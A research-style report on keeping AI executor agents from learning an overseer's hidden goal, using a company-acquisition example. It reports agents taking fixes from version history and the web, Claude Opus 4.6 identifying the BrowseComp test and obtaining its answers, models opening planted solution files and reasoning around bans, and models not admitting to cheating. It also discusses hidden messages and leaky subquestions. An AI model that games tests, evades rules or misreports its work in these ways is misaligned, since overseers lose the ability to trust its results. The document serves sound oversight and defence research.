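Asking questions separately doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested Chain-of-Verification on chemistry facts with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and found no real improvement on any kind of fact. They used one call for each of the four stages, so the models apparently answered all the checking questions for an item in a single call, as in the two-step version. When software instead checked the models' claims against a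 database and supplied the correct value for any it flagged, the models corrected 80–97% of the flagged errors. The debts executor therefore still needs F's accounts, even if it works in isolation.

Results for reviewing whole documents are weaker. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could find 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors found. A reviewer in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and one in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Song had first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but from a single run. The revised version excludes another run whose records Song could not verify. A second review in the original session did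 significantly worse, at 21.7%, but its prompt was also in a different language.

One of Song's comparisons comes closer to hiding a goal. Two reviewers worked in fresh sessions, but only one saw the request that had produced the work. The reviewer that saw the request scored 23.8%, and the one that saw only the work scored 28.6%. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057), and the order reversed in one of the three runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reanalyses the data, points out that comparing fresh-session with same-session review changes two things at once, since a fresh session removes both the conversation and the request.

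### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 suggested-answer comparison on a current reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The 9.2-point figure comes from a single model several generations old. Newer studies cover parts of the question.

The closest experiment on accuracy is by Madhwal and colleagues, who ran the same plans in one shared call and in isolated calls. Averaged over six question sets, the isolated calls scored 3.9 points lower than the shared call with GPT-5.1 and 3.7 points lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those gaps are almost the same as the 3.8-point gap from 2023, but here too the prompts differed, because only the shared call included worked examples. The study did not test wrong suggestions.

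How much isolation still helps depends on how easily misleading context sways newer models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one wrong solution into the context of reasoning models and asked them to check it before solving the problem afresh. On four sets of hard competition mathematics, accuracy fell by an average of about 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, but by only 3 for GPT-5 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore the weaker models' accuracy on most tasks. If user suggestions behave like wrong solutions, isolation would protect the strongest models from much less than it did in 2023, while reducing accuracy by a similar amount.

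User suggestions may work differently, however, because a model has an incentive to please the user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) restarts a model's reasoning from each sentence and counts how often it reaches the correct answer, to trace how the model comes to accept a user's wrong one. In one example, a user asks what happens at the edges of tectonic plates, suggests tidal waves and sedimentation, and mentions that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village. The reasoning favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence brings in the village. Such influence is usually harder to see. When reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, according to research cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

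Telling the model to disregard the user's wishes may not protect against bias as well as isolation does. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such instructions on disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore that fact, or to answer as if it did not know which party was the user, left a significant bias towards the user. Asking it not to be sycophantic produced a bias against the user. A debts executor that knows the chair wants the deal might similarly overcorrect by overstating F's debts.

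*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, which made the models less sycophantic but also worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources in the same prompt. A debts executor altered in this way might be less swayed by the chair's hopes but also disregard a note in the accounts that corrects an earlier figure. Leaving the chair's view out of the executor's input avoids this trade-off.

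## Keeping the goal out of the wording of subquestions

Withholding the chair's emails from the executor handling the debts subquestion achieves little if the decomposer writes the chair's hopes into that subquestion. The executor has to see the subquestion, so the overseer can't withhold it and can only control what it contains.

### How a question gives the goal away

The approved question about debts is "What debts must F repay within two years?" The table lists plain versions of the questions beside versions that favour the deal.

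| | Plain version | Version shaped by the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | What debts must F repay within two years? | Why are the debts F must repay within two years manageable? |
| Leading verb | List the debts F must repay within two years. | Confirm that F has no serious debts to repay within two years. |
| Needless detail | What debts must F repay within two years? | What debts must F repay within two years? This is for Thursday's paper on our offer. |
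| Choice of what to ask | What debts must F repay within two years? | What debts must F repay within two years, leaving out any it can extend? |
| Repeated asking | The plain question, asked once | The plain question, put to new executors until one omits the 23-month loan |

The executor learns which answer is welcome from the presupposition and the leading verb, and learns about the purchase from the needless detail. The choice of what to ask can skew the result even if the executor learns nothing from it. If a question covers only debts due within 22 months, for example, an honest executor will answer correctly, but the committee will get a figure that leaves out the awkward loan.

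Asking repeatedly can produce the desired answer even if every executor is perfectly isolated and receives exactly the approved text. Suppose an executor omits the loan 20% of the time. If the decomposer asks five new executors, the chance that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the decomposer can pass on that answer alone. Asking again within a single conversation also pressures the executor. Adding "Are you sure?" can make models reverse correct answers, according to research cited in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

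Small changes in wording change models' answers. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models as yes-or-no questions. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a model's preference between them cancelled out. When the user claimed to have settled on an option before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models. The effects of tags at the end of a sentence were harder to predict. "Maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?", and 35 models agreed significantly less with "right?" than with a neutral question. An overseer who expects confident wording to increase agreement would sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong.

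*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an added remark favoured or opposed an answer. It divided how often a model gave an answer when nudged towards it by how often the model gave that answer when nudged away, then took the base-10 logarithm as the score. A score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. When the models had to choose the better of two written answers, average scores ran from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3. Remarks phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect, which is a reason to be wary of subquestions that begin with "Confirm that".

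Both studies used questions without a correct answer, but F's accounts constrain the debts executor's answer much more. Wording probably matters most where the accounts leave room for judgement, as with the extendable loan.

### Why rewarding results produces hints

A decomposer can learn to write leading questions even if no one intends it to. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the trainers score recommendations by how convincing they look, and the decomposer writes "Confirm that" in a few attempts. In those attempts, the executor plays down the loan, the recommendation reads more smoothly, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Training then reinforces the hint along with the rest of the decomposer's wording, because the score doesn't distinguish a clearer question from a more suggestive one. Over thousands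 of tasks, even this small advantage can lead the decomposer to use the hint regularly. This can happen even if the trainers leave the executors unchanged.

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) gives an early, harmless example of a question writer trained in this way. It placed a model between the user and a fixed question-answering system. The model sent the system many rewordings of each question, combined the results into the best answer it could, and received a reward for answer quality. Its successful rewordings looked quite different from natural paraphrases. A follow-up, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), found that the model had drifted from well-formed language towards less fluent but more effective search queries. An overseer who has to approve such questions would find it harder to see what they imply.

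Research on tutoring is closer to the committee's problem, because the question writer can give away what it should withhold. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor a fixed student model in mathematics. The reward was the share of the student's answers that were correct after the conversation, minus a penalty λ if judges objected to the teaching, for example because the tutor had given away the solution.

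| | Untrained tutor | Trained, λ = 0 | Trained, λ = 0.75 | Trained, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that gave away the solution | 29.3% | 89.5% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Rise in the student's success rate, in points | 11.3 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |

A tutor trained with no penalty learnt to tell the student the answer. Tutors trained with little or no penalty also asked questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the student nothing to work out, even when their instructions forbade it. A decomposer doesn't know F's true debts, but it knows which figure would help the recommendation, and it could learn to word a subquestion so that the executor has only that figure to report.

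Removing the reward for giving away solutions does not necessarily stop a tutor from doing so. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested the student on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so the student could no longer see a solution the tutor had merely stated. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained this way still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. The rate fell to 31% when the researchers also gave a fixed penalty to any conversation that contained a false statement or a handed-over solution. The student's gains were almost the same in both cases, so the learning reward had not discouraged handing over solutions. The researchers ran each version only once, at one model size. For a decomposer, the result suggests that trainers should penalize hints, since making them useless may leave existing habits in place.

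These absolute rates depend heavily on the test. The same untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave away 29.3% of solutions in the 2025 study and 93% in the 2026 one, which used a different judge and set-up.

### MosaicLeaks

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of goal-revealing wording in a research system. It contains 1,001 research tasks in which an agent has to alternate between a company's private documents and the public web. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one becomes part of a later one. For example, an agent might learn from an internal file that a grocer's online traffic grew by 15%, then need to find a web page that also contains the figure 15%. A language model acts as an observer and sees only the agent's web searches, in order. The benchmark is named after the mosaic effect, in which harmless pieces of information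 reveal a secret when combined.

Gurung and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. They rewarded both for doing the task and also penalized one for leakage. They then tested the two versions on 344 tasks about a company that had not appeared in training.

| | Untrained | Trained for the task | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved completely | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
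| Tasks that leaked a private fact, fully or partly | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Tasks in which the observer guessed the research question | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |
| Web searches per task | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Training for the task alone improved the model's research but also made it leak more information. Adding a leakage penalty to training removed most of the leakage and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.2 points. Two other small models also leaked more after task training and less when training included the penalty.

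The penalty uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a set of searches reveals a private fact. The penalty for each new batch of searches is the larger of two amounts: how far the batch's own probability exceeds 0.5, and how much the batch raises the probability for all recent searches together, counting only the part of the increase above 0.5. Suppose the new batch scores 0.3 alone, the earlier searches score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.8. The batch alone is below 0.5, but it raises the combined score to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.3. Penalizing only what a batch reveals by itself left leakage at 15.1%, and penalizing only what combinations add left it at 14.5%, compared with 6.5% for the full penalty.

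The penalised model mostly learnt to search for the same thing less specifically. In one task, the untrained model searched for a named company's cloud migration announcement and the percentage of its infrastructure involved, while the penalised model searched for cloud migration trends in healthcare technology. Both solved the task. Across the test set, the share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

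The committee wants to hide its purpose, so correct guesses at the research question matter more to it than leaked facts. The penalty looks weaker on that measure. The classifier was trained to detect private facts, so any fall in correct guesses was a by-product, and most of the fall disappeared with a better observer. On 100 of the tasks, the usual observer guessed the research question in 19% of cases after penalised training. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed it in 76% of cases from the same searches, compared with 96% from the untrained model's searches and 99% from those of the model trained on the task alone. Opus also marked its own guesses, so more lenient marking may explain part of the difference between the two observers. Guessing was also easier than it would be for the committee's executors, because the research question was made up of the questions that the searches were meant to answer,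 whereas a search about F's debts is one step further from the question of whether to buy F.

Gurung and colleagues warned models that outsiders might see their searches, with uneven results. In the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, leakage fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 48.7% to 44.5%. The model seemed mainly to search less often rather than word its searches differently. The warning cut leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% in Gemma4-31B-IT but had no effect on StepFun-3.5-Flash. It also didn't help the model trained on the task alone, which leaked in 52.0% of tasks with the warning and 51.8% without it. A warning in the decomposer's prompt may therefore fail after task-only training, when it is most needed.

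Several differences limit what the committee can infer from these results:

- The secret was mostly company data, such as growth figures and deadlines, and not the purpose of the work.
- The observer was a bystander who saw every search in order. An isolated executor sees one subquestion, but its answer affects the result. In the benchmark, a leak did nothing to persuade the search engine, whereas a hint to the debts executor can directly raise the decomposer's reward. The pressure to leak could therefore be stronger in the committee's system.
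- The model received rewards at each stage, for example for finding the document that held the answer. Rewarding only the final outcome had made training unstable, so the experiment does not show what a pure outcome reward would do.
- The researchers selected questions that tempt an agent to put private information into its searches, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

Part of the rise in leaks after task training also came from running more searches, and a rough calculation suggests that this part may be large. If every search by the untrained model had the same independent chance of leaking, leaks in 34.0% of tasks at 3.8 searches per task would imply a chance of about 10% per search. At that rate, 7.4 searches would leak in about 55% of tasks, slightly more than the 51.8% observed. Task training may therefore have changed the number of searches much more than their wording.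 The same calculation gives about 1% per search for the penalised model. That model searched more often than the untrained one, so its improvement must have come from what it wrote in its searches.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have measured a similar effect in concept bottleneck models, a type of neural network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines them as having two parts. The first maps an input, such as a knee X-ray, to named concepts, such as bone spurs. The second predicts the final result, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. Like the committee's subquestions, the concepts form a readable middle layer through which all information is supposed to pass.

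Developers can train the two parts separately or jointly. In separate training, the first part learns only to predict the concepts correctly. In joint training, it also learns from errors in the final prediction, so it can learn to pass on any information that improves that prediction, even if the information doesn't belong to the concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed this by comparing models that had only one concept with predictors that received the concept's true value. A model that passes on only the concept should not do much better than its matching predictor. On knee X-rays, the predictors had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 on a scale of arthritis severity, depending on the concept. Separately trained models did about as well, at 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their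 single concept must have carried other information about the X-ray.

The effect is strongest if the list of concepts leaves something out. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a task whose answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, and a model with a middle layer for only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a predictor given the exact values of those two facts scored 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because it had encoded the missing fact in the values for the other two. If the committee's plan omitted F's pension deficit, and the deficit affected the reward, training on results would similarly push the decomposer to bring pensions into the questions about debts or lawsuits.

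Separate training did not always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten fours and fives, but showed it no fours or fives and did not train it to help tell odd digits from even ones. A second model then had to tell odd from even using only the first model's two outputs. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The outputs were probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher value, so the outputs revealed much about the digit's shape.

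A layer of numbers can carry fine distinctions that a short English question can't, so the sizes of these effects don't transfer to subquestions. But the experiments show that a channel's readable label may not match the information it carries, and that training two parts on the same final result can fill the channel with other information.

### Remedies

The overseer can approve the exact text of each subquestion, after the decomposer has filled in any blanks, and have software send that text unchanged. This should catch "Confirm that" and the remark about Thursday's paper. It is less reliable for subtle wording, since a reader would hardly expect "maybe?" and "right?" to differ by 27 points. Reading questions one at a time also doesn't show whether the same question is asked repeatedly. The overseer therefore has to approve the number of calls too, and the software should give the recomposer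 every answer so that the decomposer can't choose among them.

With fixed templates, the decomposer fills in blanks but doesn't choose the wording. A template can still be biased. Parikh tried three neutral ways of asking about the same choices, and average agreement was 31%, 48% or 71% depending on the version. But if the template is the same for every goal, the executor can't infer the real goal from its bias, and the overseer can measure that bias in advance. The decomposer can still pass information through the blanks, as the earlier count of bits showed, and can favour the deal through the period or kind of debt it selects.

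Another option is to have a second model, which does not know the goal, rewrite each subquestion. It can't add the goal, and it may remove suggestive phrases. However, a faithful rewriter keeps the meaning, which may itself reveal the goal. For example, a rewrite of "What debts must F repay within two years, leaving out any it can extend?" should keep the exclusion. In the result with handwritten digits, too, the first model passed on useful information about the final task without knowing what the task was. The rewriter is safer if it receives only the facts approved for release, such as the firm and the period, and writes the question from those, but then it does little that a template wouldn't.

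A leakage penalty changes how the decomposer tends to word subquestions and can preserve most of its performance, as the tutor and MosaicLeaks experiments showed. It is only as good as the observer that measures the leakage. The MosaicLeaks classifier caught 76% of the leaks in its test set, and training a model against it rewards wording that leaks without being caught. For the committee, the observer should try to guess the purpose and the preferred answer from the subquestions, and the trainers should check the result with a stronger observer that wasn't used in training. Even then, a penalty lowers the rate of leakage but doesn't guarantee that a particular question won't leak.

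Removing names and figures by software takes few resources and works on any model. Gurung and colleagues tried two versions on an agent's web searches. One removed the company's name and any names, dates or figures the agent had already seen in private documents, and the other removed all names, dates and figures.

| | Nothing removed | Items from private documents removed | All items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
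| Trained for the task: tasks solved | 59.3% | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| Trained for the task: research question guessed | 63.5% | 36.6% | 14.3% |
| Trained with the penalty: tasks solved | 58.1% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Trained with the penalty: research question guessed | 24.2% | 14.0% | 4.7% |

Combining the penalty with full removal also cut the leakage of private facts to 1.1%. These figures come from the weaker observer, so they may overstate how well the method works. The method also suits the committee's problem poorly. The software would delete F's name and the two-year window, which the debts executor needs, but keep "new owner", "manageable" and "confirm" because they are ordinary words.

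A designer can also make the executor less responsive to hints. In tests on debate questions, Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to let the user's premise influence them was unreliable and made some models more compliant. They got better results by showing the models ten worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score under strongly worded remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02. The method overcorrected in Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, by making it lean further. The method also can't help if the decomposer has chosen a narrow question, because a model that ignores every hint will still answer the question it receives.

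A decomposer could also, in principle, deliberately hide a message in wording that looks ordinary to every reader, and no remedy that relies on inspecting the text can rule this out.

Of these remedies, fixed templates with a fixed number of calls give the overseer the firmest control, but they make gaps in the plan more harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them will often be inaccurate. This argument would favour letting the committee's decomposer word its questions freely, so that the pension deficit can still affect the recommendation, but the overseer would not know which answer contained it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if a model does much better when its middle layer can carry extra information, its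 list of concepts probably needs revising. The committee could likewise use past purchases to compare recommendations made with free wording and with templates. If free wording does clearly better, the overseer should look for a missing question, and can then approve a fifth one about pensions.

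## Separating files, tools and other shared state

A fresh context controls what an executor reads first, and if the executor has no tools, that is all it reads. An executor with a file browser and web search can also read whatever those tools can access, so its answer depends on the committee's folders as well as on its subquestion. Clearing the conversation does not change those folders.

Suppose the executors share a project folder and have finished a first round of work on firm F, and the recomposer has saved a draft that recommends the purchase. The overseer then notices that no subquestion covers pensions, approves a fifth one and runs all five again. The new debts executor starts with an empty context and lists the folder to find F's accounts. Beside them is a file called "recommendation_draft", which shows that a decision is pending. The executor then searches every file for the word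 "loan", as a careful analyst might, and the results include a sentence from the draft: "F's debts look manageable if the lender extends the loan due in month 23." Its context now contains the preferred answer and an earlier subanswer, although its subquestion contained neither.

### Routes to the goal

For a private purchase, the goal is probably most likely to leak through the sources closest to the work. From most to least likely, these are shared folders and plan files, version history, persistent memory, tool descriptions and logs, caches, and the open web. This order is a judgement and would change for a different secret.

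A plan file is the most direct way for an executor to learn the final goal, because it may contain the whole decomposition and the reason for it. Telling each agent which files belong to it is a weak safeguard. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*) studied harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages between agents. In 210 tasks, they placed plausible but off-limits records among those the agents needed, and used hidden logs to record what each agent opened and sent. On a scale where 1 means no violations, single agents scored 0.85 for keeping to the permitted files and records, and teams scored 0.63. In every harness tested, more than half the agents in a team broke a rule in the average task. The teams were better at choosing whom to contact (0.84) than at limiting what they passed on (0.58).

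Deleting the draft recommendation doesn't help if an executor can restore it from the folder's version history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined this route for the coding company Cursor. Agents had to fix bugs that programmers of public projects had already repaired. A second model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the agent had taken the repair from the project's stored history in 9% of them and found it on the public web in 57%. The web was the larger route because the repairs were public, but the committee's interest in F should not be public.

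Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent records useful methods in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal someone's unpublished project. The agent stores whatever improves its work and has no way to separate notes that are safe to share from those that aren't. Similarly, a debts executor might find a note from the last purchase saying that the committee prefers extendable loans to be counted as long-term.

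*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how far private facts spread when one agent delegates to another. A typical scenario had 29 private facts, of which the task needed 3, and any unneeded fact that turned up counted as a leak. Shared memory leaked in 46.7% of runs, messages between agents in 68.8%, and final answers in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs the final answer was clean but the memory or messages were not, so an overseer who read only final answers would have missed those leaks. Memory leaked in 46.4% of runs without an attacker, so attackers were not the main cause. The averages are a poor guide to any particular current system, because the models were older and messages leaked in anywhere from 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large.

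Tool descriptions are easy to overlook, but an executor reads them even if it never uses the tool. A search tool described as "searches the F acquisition files" reveals the goal before work begins. Error messages can also reveal it by printing a file's full path. In a smaller sample, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents put unneeded private facts into their requests to outside tools in 62–86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and into logs even more often. If a later executor can read those logs, perhaps to find out why a tool failed, it can read the facts too.

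If all the executors share one login for a court register, the one checking debts may see in the list of recent searches that someone has just looked up disputes over changes of ownership. Even without such a list, an executor can infer from an unusually fast reply that another has made the same request, because a tool with a cache stores earlier results so that it can return them quickly.

The open web comes last only while the purchase stays private, since any news report of it could turn up in an executor's search.

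### Claude Opus 4.6 on the BrowseComp test

An isolated executor can guess its purpose from the form of the question, but it can't check the guess without tools. In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 agents that both guessed and checked while working on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The setup resembled the committee's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an orchestrator whose only tool was starting subagents delegated the research to them. Each subagent had its own context and could search the web, read pages and run code.

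The news site The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* that in two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a question came from a test because it was extremely specific. The model then identified the test, found its materials and obtained the answers. It tried the same approach in another 16 runs but failed for technical reasons. Nobody had told the model not to search for the test, and Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as an alignment failure.

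Anthropic's checks flagged unintended solutions of any kind in 11 problems (0.87%) with multiple agents and 3 (0.24%) with a single agent. This is weak evidence that delegation makes such solutions more common, because if they were equally common with one agent or several, 14 cases would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The single-agent count also includes only cases that an earlier check had missed. For a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 cases with multiple agents and 9 further cases with a single agent.

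These rates may be too low for newer models. When Jain blocked access to the web and the version history on one coding test, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point, while Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1 points. GPT models generally showed smaller drops, so a model's training seems to matter as well as its ability.

Anthropic's engineers also noticed that the agents were leaving traces for one another. Some shopping sites automatically turn a search query into a lasting page that other people can find. Agents worked on the same questions in run after run, so their queries accumulated on these pages, and one later agent correctly concluded that others had searched for the same puzzle. It is unclear how much the later agents gained from this, but executors with separate contexts and folders can still pass information to each other through a public website. A query about F's suitability as a takeover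 target could still be on such a page when the committee runs its second round.

### Telling executors not to look

The easiest precaution is to instruct the agent to leave certain files alone. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested how well this works on 89 coding and command-line tasks. The researchers added a folder called "admin" to each task, containing the worked solution and the grading tests, which designers normally keep from the agent. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, and software recorded every time an agent opened one of them. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did so.

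| | No instruction | Vague warning about unintended solutions | "Do not access files with solution or tests" | "Don't read the content of admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vague warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the agents. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, the rise could be due to chance. Forbidding the folder by name stopped three agents from using it at all. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule banned reading the files but might still allow running them. Claude Opus 5, warned only that the environment might leak information, looked up the method in the solution file because it considered this different from taking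 the answer. The true cheating rates may be higher, because the software could detect only the use of the planted files.

An overseer can rarely use the most effective wording, because an instruction such as "Don't open the F acquisition folder" reveals the acquisition to the executor. A warning vague enough to avoid this is the kind that worked least well. The instruction also has to cover every place where the goal might appear, including places nobody has thought of.

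Also, a reviewer who stops the debts executor halfway through will often be too late. When agents in runs with the vague warning opened a planted file, half the time they did so in the first quarter of the run.

These agents had a strong reason to look in the files, which contained the solution to their task. A draft recommendation would help less with a question about debts, so executors might look for it less often, but they could still come across it while looking for the accounts. Asking them afterwards whether they saw it is not a dependable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

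### One workspace per subtask

A firmer approach is to give the executor a workspace that does not contain the secret. Ordinary software, not the decomposer, should build this workspace from a list the overseer has approved. Each of the procedure's seven steps takes something away from the executor.

| Step | Sign that it has failed | What the executor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new, empty workspace for the subtask | The executor opens a file that the software did not put there | Work another executor has already done, such as converting the accounts into a spreadsheet |
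| Copy in only the declared inputs | The workspace contains a file that is not on the approved list | Documents nobody thought to declare, such as the loan agreement |
| Make the inputs read-only where possible | An input differs after the run from the original | The ability to correct or annotate the accounts, unless it has a scratch folder for copies |
| Remove metadata | Workspaces built for a purchase and for a bank loan differ | Authors, dates and earlier versions, which could help it notice outdated accounts |
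| Limit network access | The log shows a connection to an unapproved address, or the answer includes a fact found in no approved source | Recent news and useful sources that nobody anticipated |
| Return the result in a fixed form | A field meant for a figure or a date contains a comment | The chance to volunteer something, such as the loan due in month 25 |
| Destroy the workspace | A later executor finds a file or refers to an answer from an earlier run | Lessons learnt on earlier tasks |

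If executors must share a data store, software can instead label each item and check the label whenever an executor tries to read it.

Metadata includes file names, authors, dates, comments and tracked changes. Small inconsistencies can also be clues. In one of Jain's examples, an agent failed to reproduce a bug because its copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. The comparison in the table is a good way to find such clues. The software prepares the debts workspace once as if for the purchase and once as if for the loan, then compares every name, date and file. If nothing differs, the executor can't tell from the workspace's contents which task is real. The comparison doesn't cover what a web search will return.

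Designers can remove all or part of a project's version history. Jain deleted all of it and restarted each project from a single saved version, restoring the old history only for grading. The coding company Superconductor keeps the history up to the point where the task begins and deletes the rest. Superconductor's method would let the debts executor see how F's accounts had changed over the years, but it is safe for the committee only if the history it keeps contains no trace of the purchase.

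Network access usually involves the largest trade-off. The debts executor needs none if it has the accounts, while the lawsuits executor may need a court register. Each should be able to reach only its own approved addresses. A list of banned sites is weaker. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents retrieved a test's own answers for about 3% of questions from a site that hosts datasets. Blocking that site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, but further experiments suggested that other sites also contained answers. Turning search off completely had a much larger effect. One agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, with search as without it.

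Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages published before the test came out. The committee could use the same method to exclude reports of its interest in F, but the search would also miss any lawsuit filed after the cutoff date. The filter relied on the dates recorded for each page, which are sometimes missing, so some recent pages may still get through.

Even a short list of approved addresses can leave a gap. Jain blocked all connections except those to package registries, which supply the code libraries that programs need. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agents that used package managers, the programs that download such libraries, to install a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair. Agents succeeded by obtaining newer code in at least 0.1% of runs on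 the coding test involved. This is far below Jain's rates, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the test.

After the history was removed and network access was restricted, Opus 4.8's score on Jain's test fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Jain attributes most of the drop to the agents no longer being able to copy answers. Some of it may come from losing resources that a programmer could legitimately use, such as online documentation, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

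A fixed form for results protects the recomposer and any executor that receives the subanswer. For the debts question, the form might contain an amount, a due date and a page number for each debt. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a related measure, a filter that masked unapproved private facts in messages between agents and in shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents needed to share information. In another of their tests, an instruction to respect privacy reduced internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. The overseer can recover some of what a form excludes by adding fields. A "First repayment due after the period" field would record the loan in month 25, and would reveal nothing about the purchase if it appeared on the form for every task.

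Before destroying a workspace, the software should copy its logs to a place that no executor can read. The overseer can also test the boundary between workspaces using the method of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants files and automatically records any use of them. For example, the overseer could put a harmless file in the committee's shared folder, which an executor confined to its own workspace can't reach. If an executor opens it even once, the boundary has failed. If none does, information may still be leaking through other routes.

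Logs help only if someone checks them for the right problems. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to review the records. Reviewing each run separately may also miss violations that are visible only across many records. DebugML presents Meerkat, a tool that groups similar runs and investigates the suspicious groups. For example, a single answer about debts that leaves out an extendable loan looks like an ordinary judgement call. But if the executors leave such loans out for most purchases and include them whenever a bank is lending, the goal is reaching them somehow.

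## Enforcing the boundary with labels and checks in software

Separate workspaces suit executors whose needs the overseer can list in advance. When executors share a document store or a set of tools, software has to control which items each one may receive. The standard method is information-flow control, which labels every piece of data, carries the labels over to whatever a model produces from that data, and checks them before allowing any data transfer or action.

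### Labels and the check

A confidentiality label records who may read an item, and an integrity label records how far to trust it. When a model reads several items, its output gets a label at least as strict as each of theirs, because it is hard to tell which items the model used. In an example from Costa and colleagues, readers A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text derived from both.

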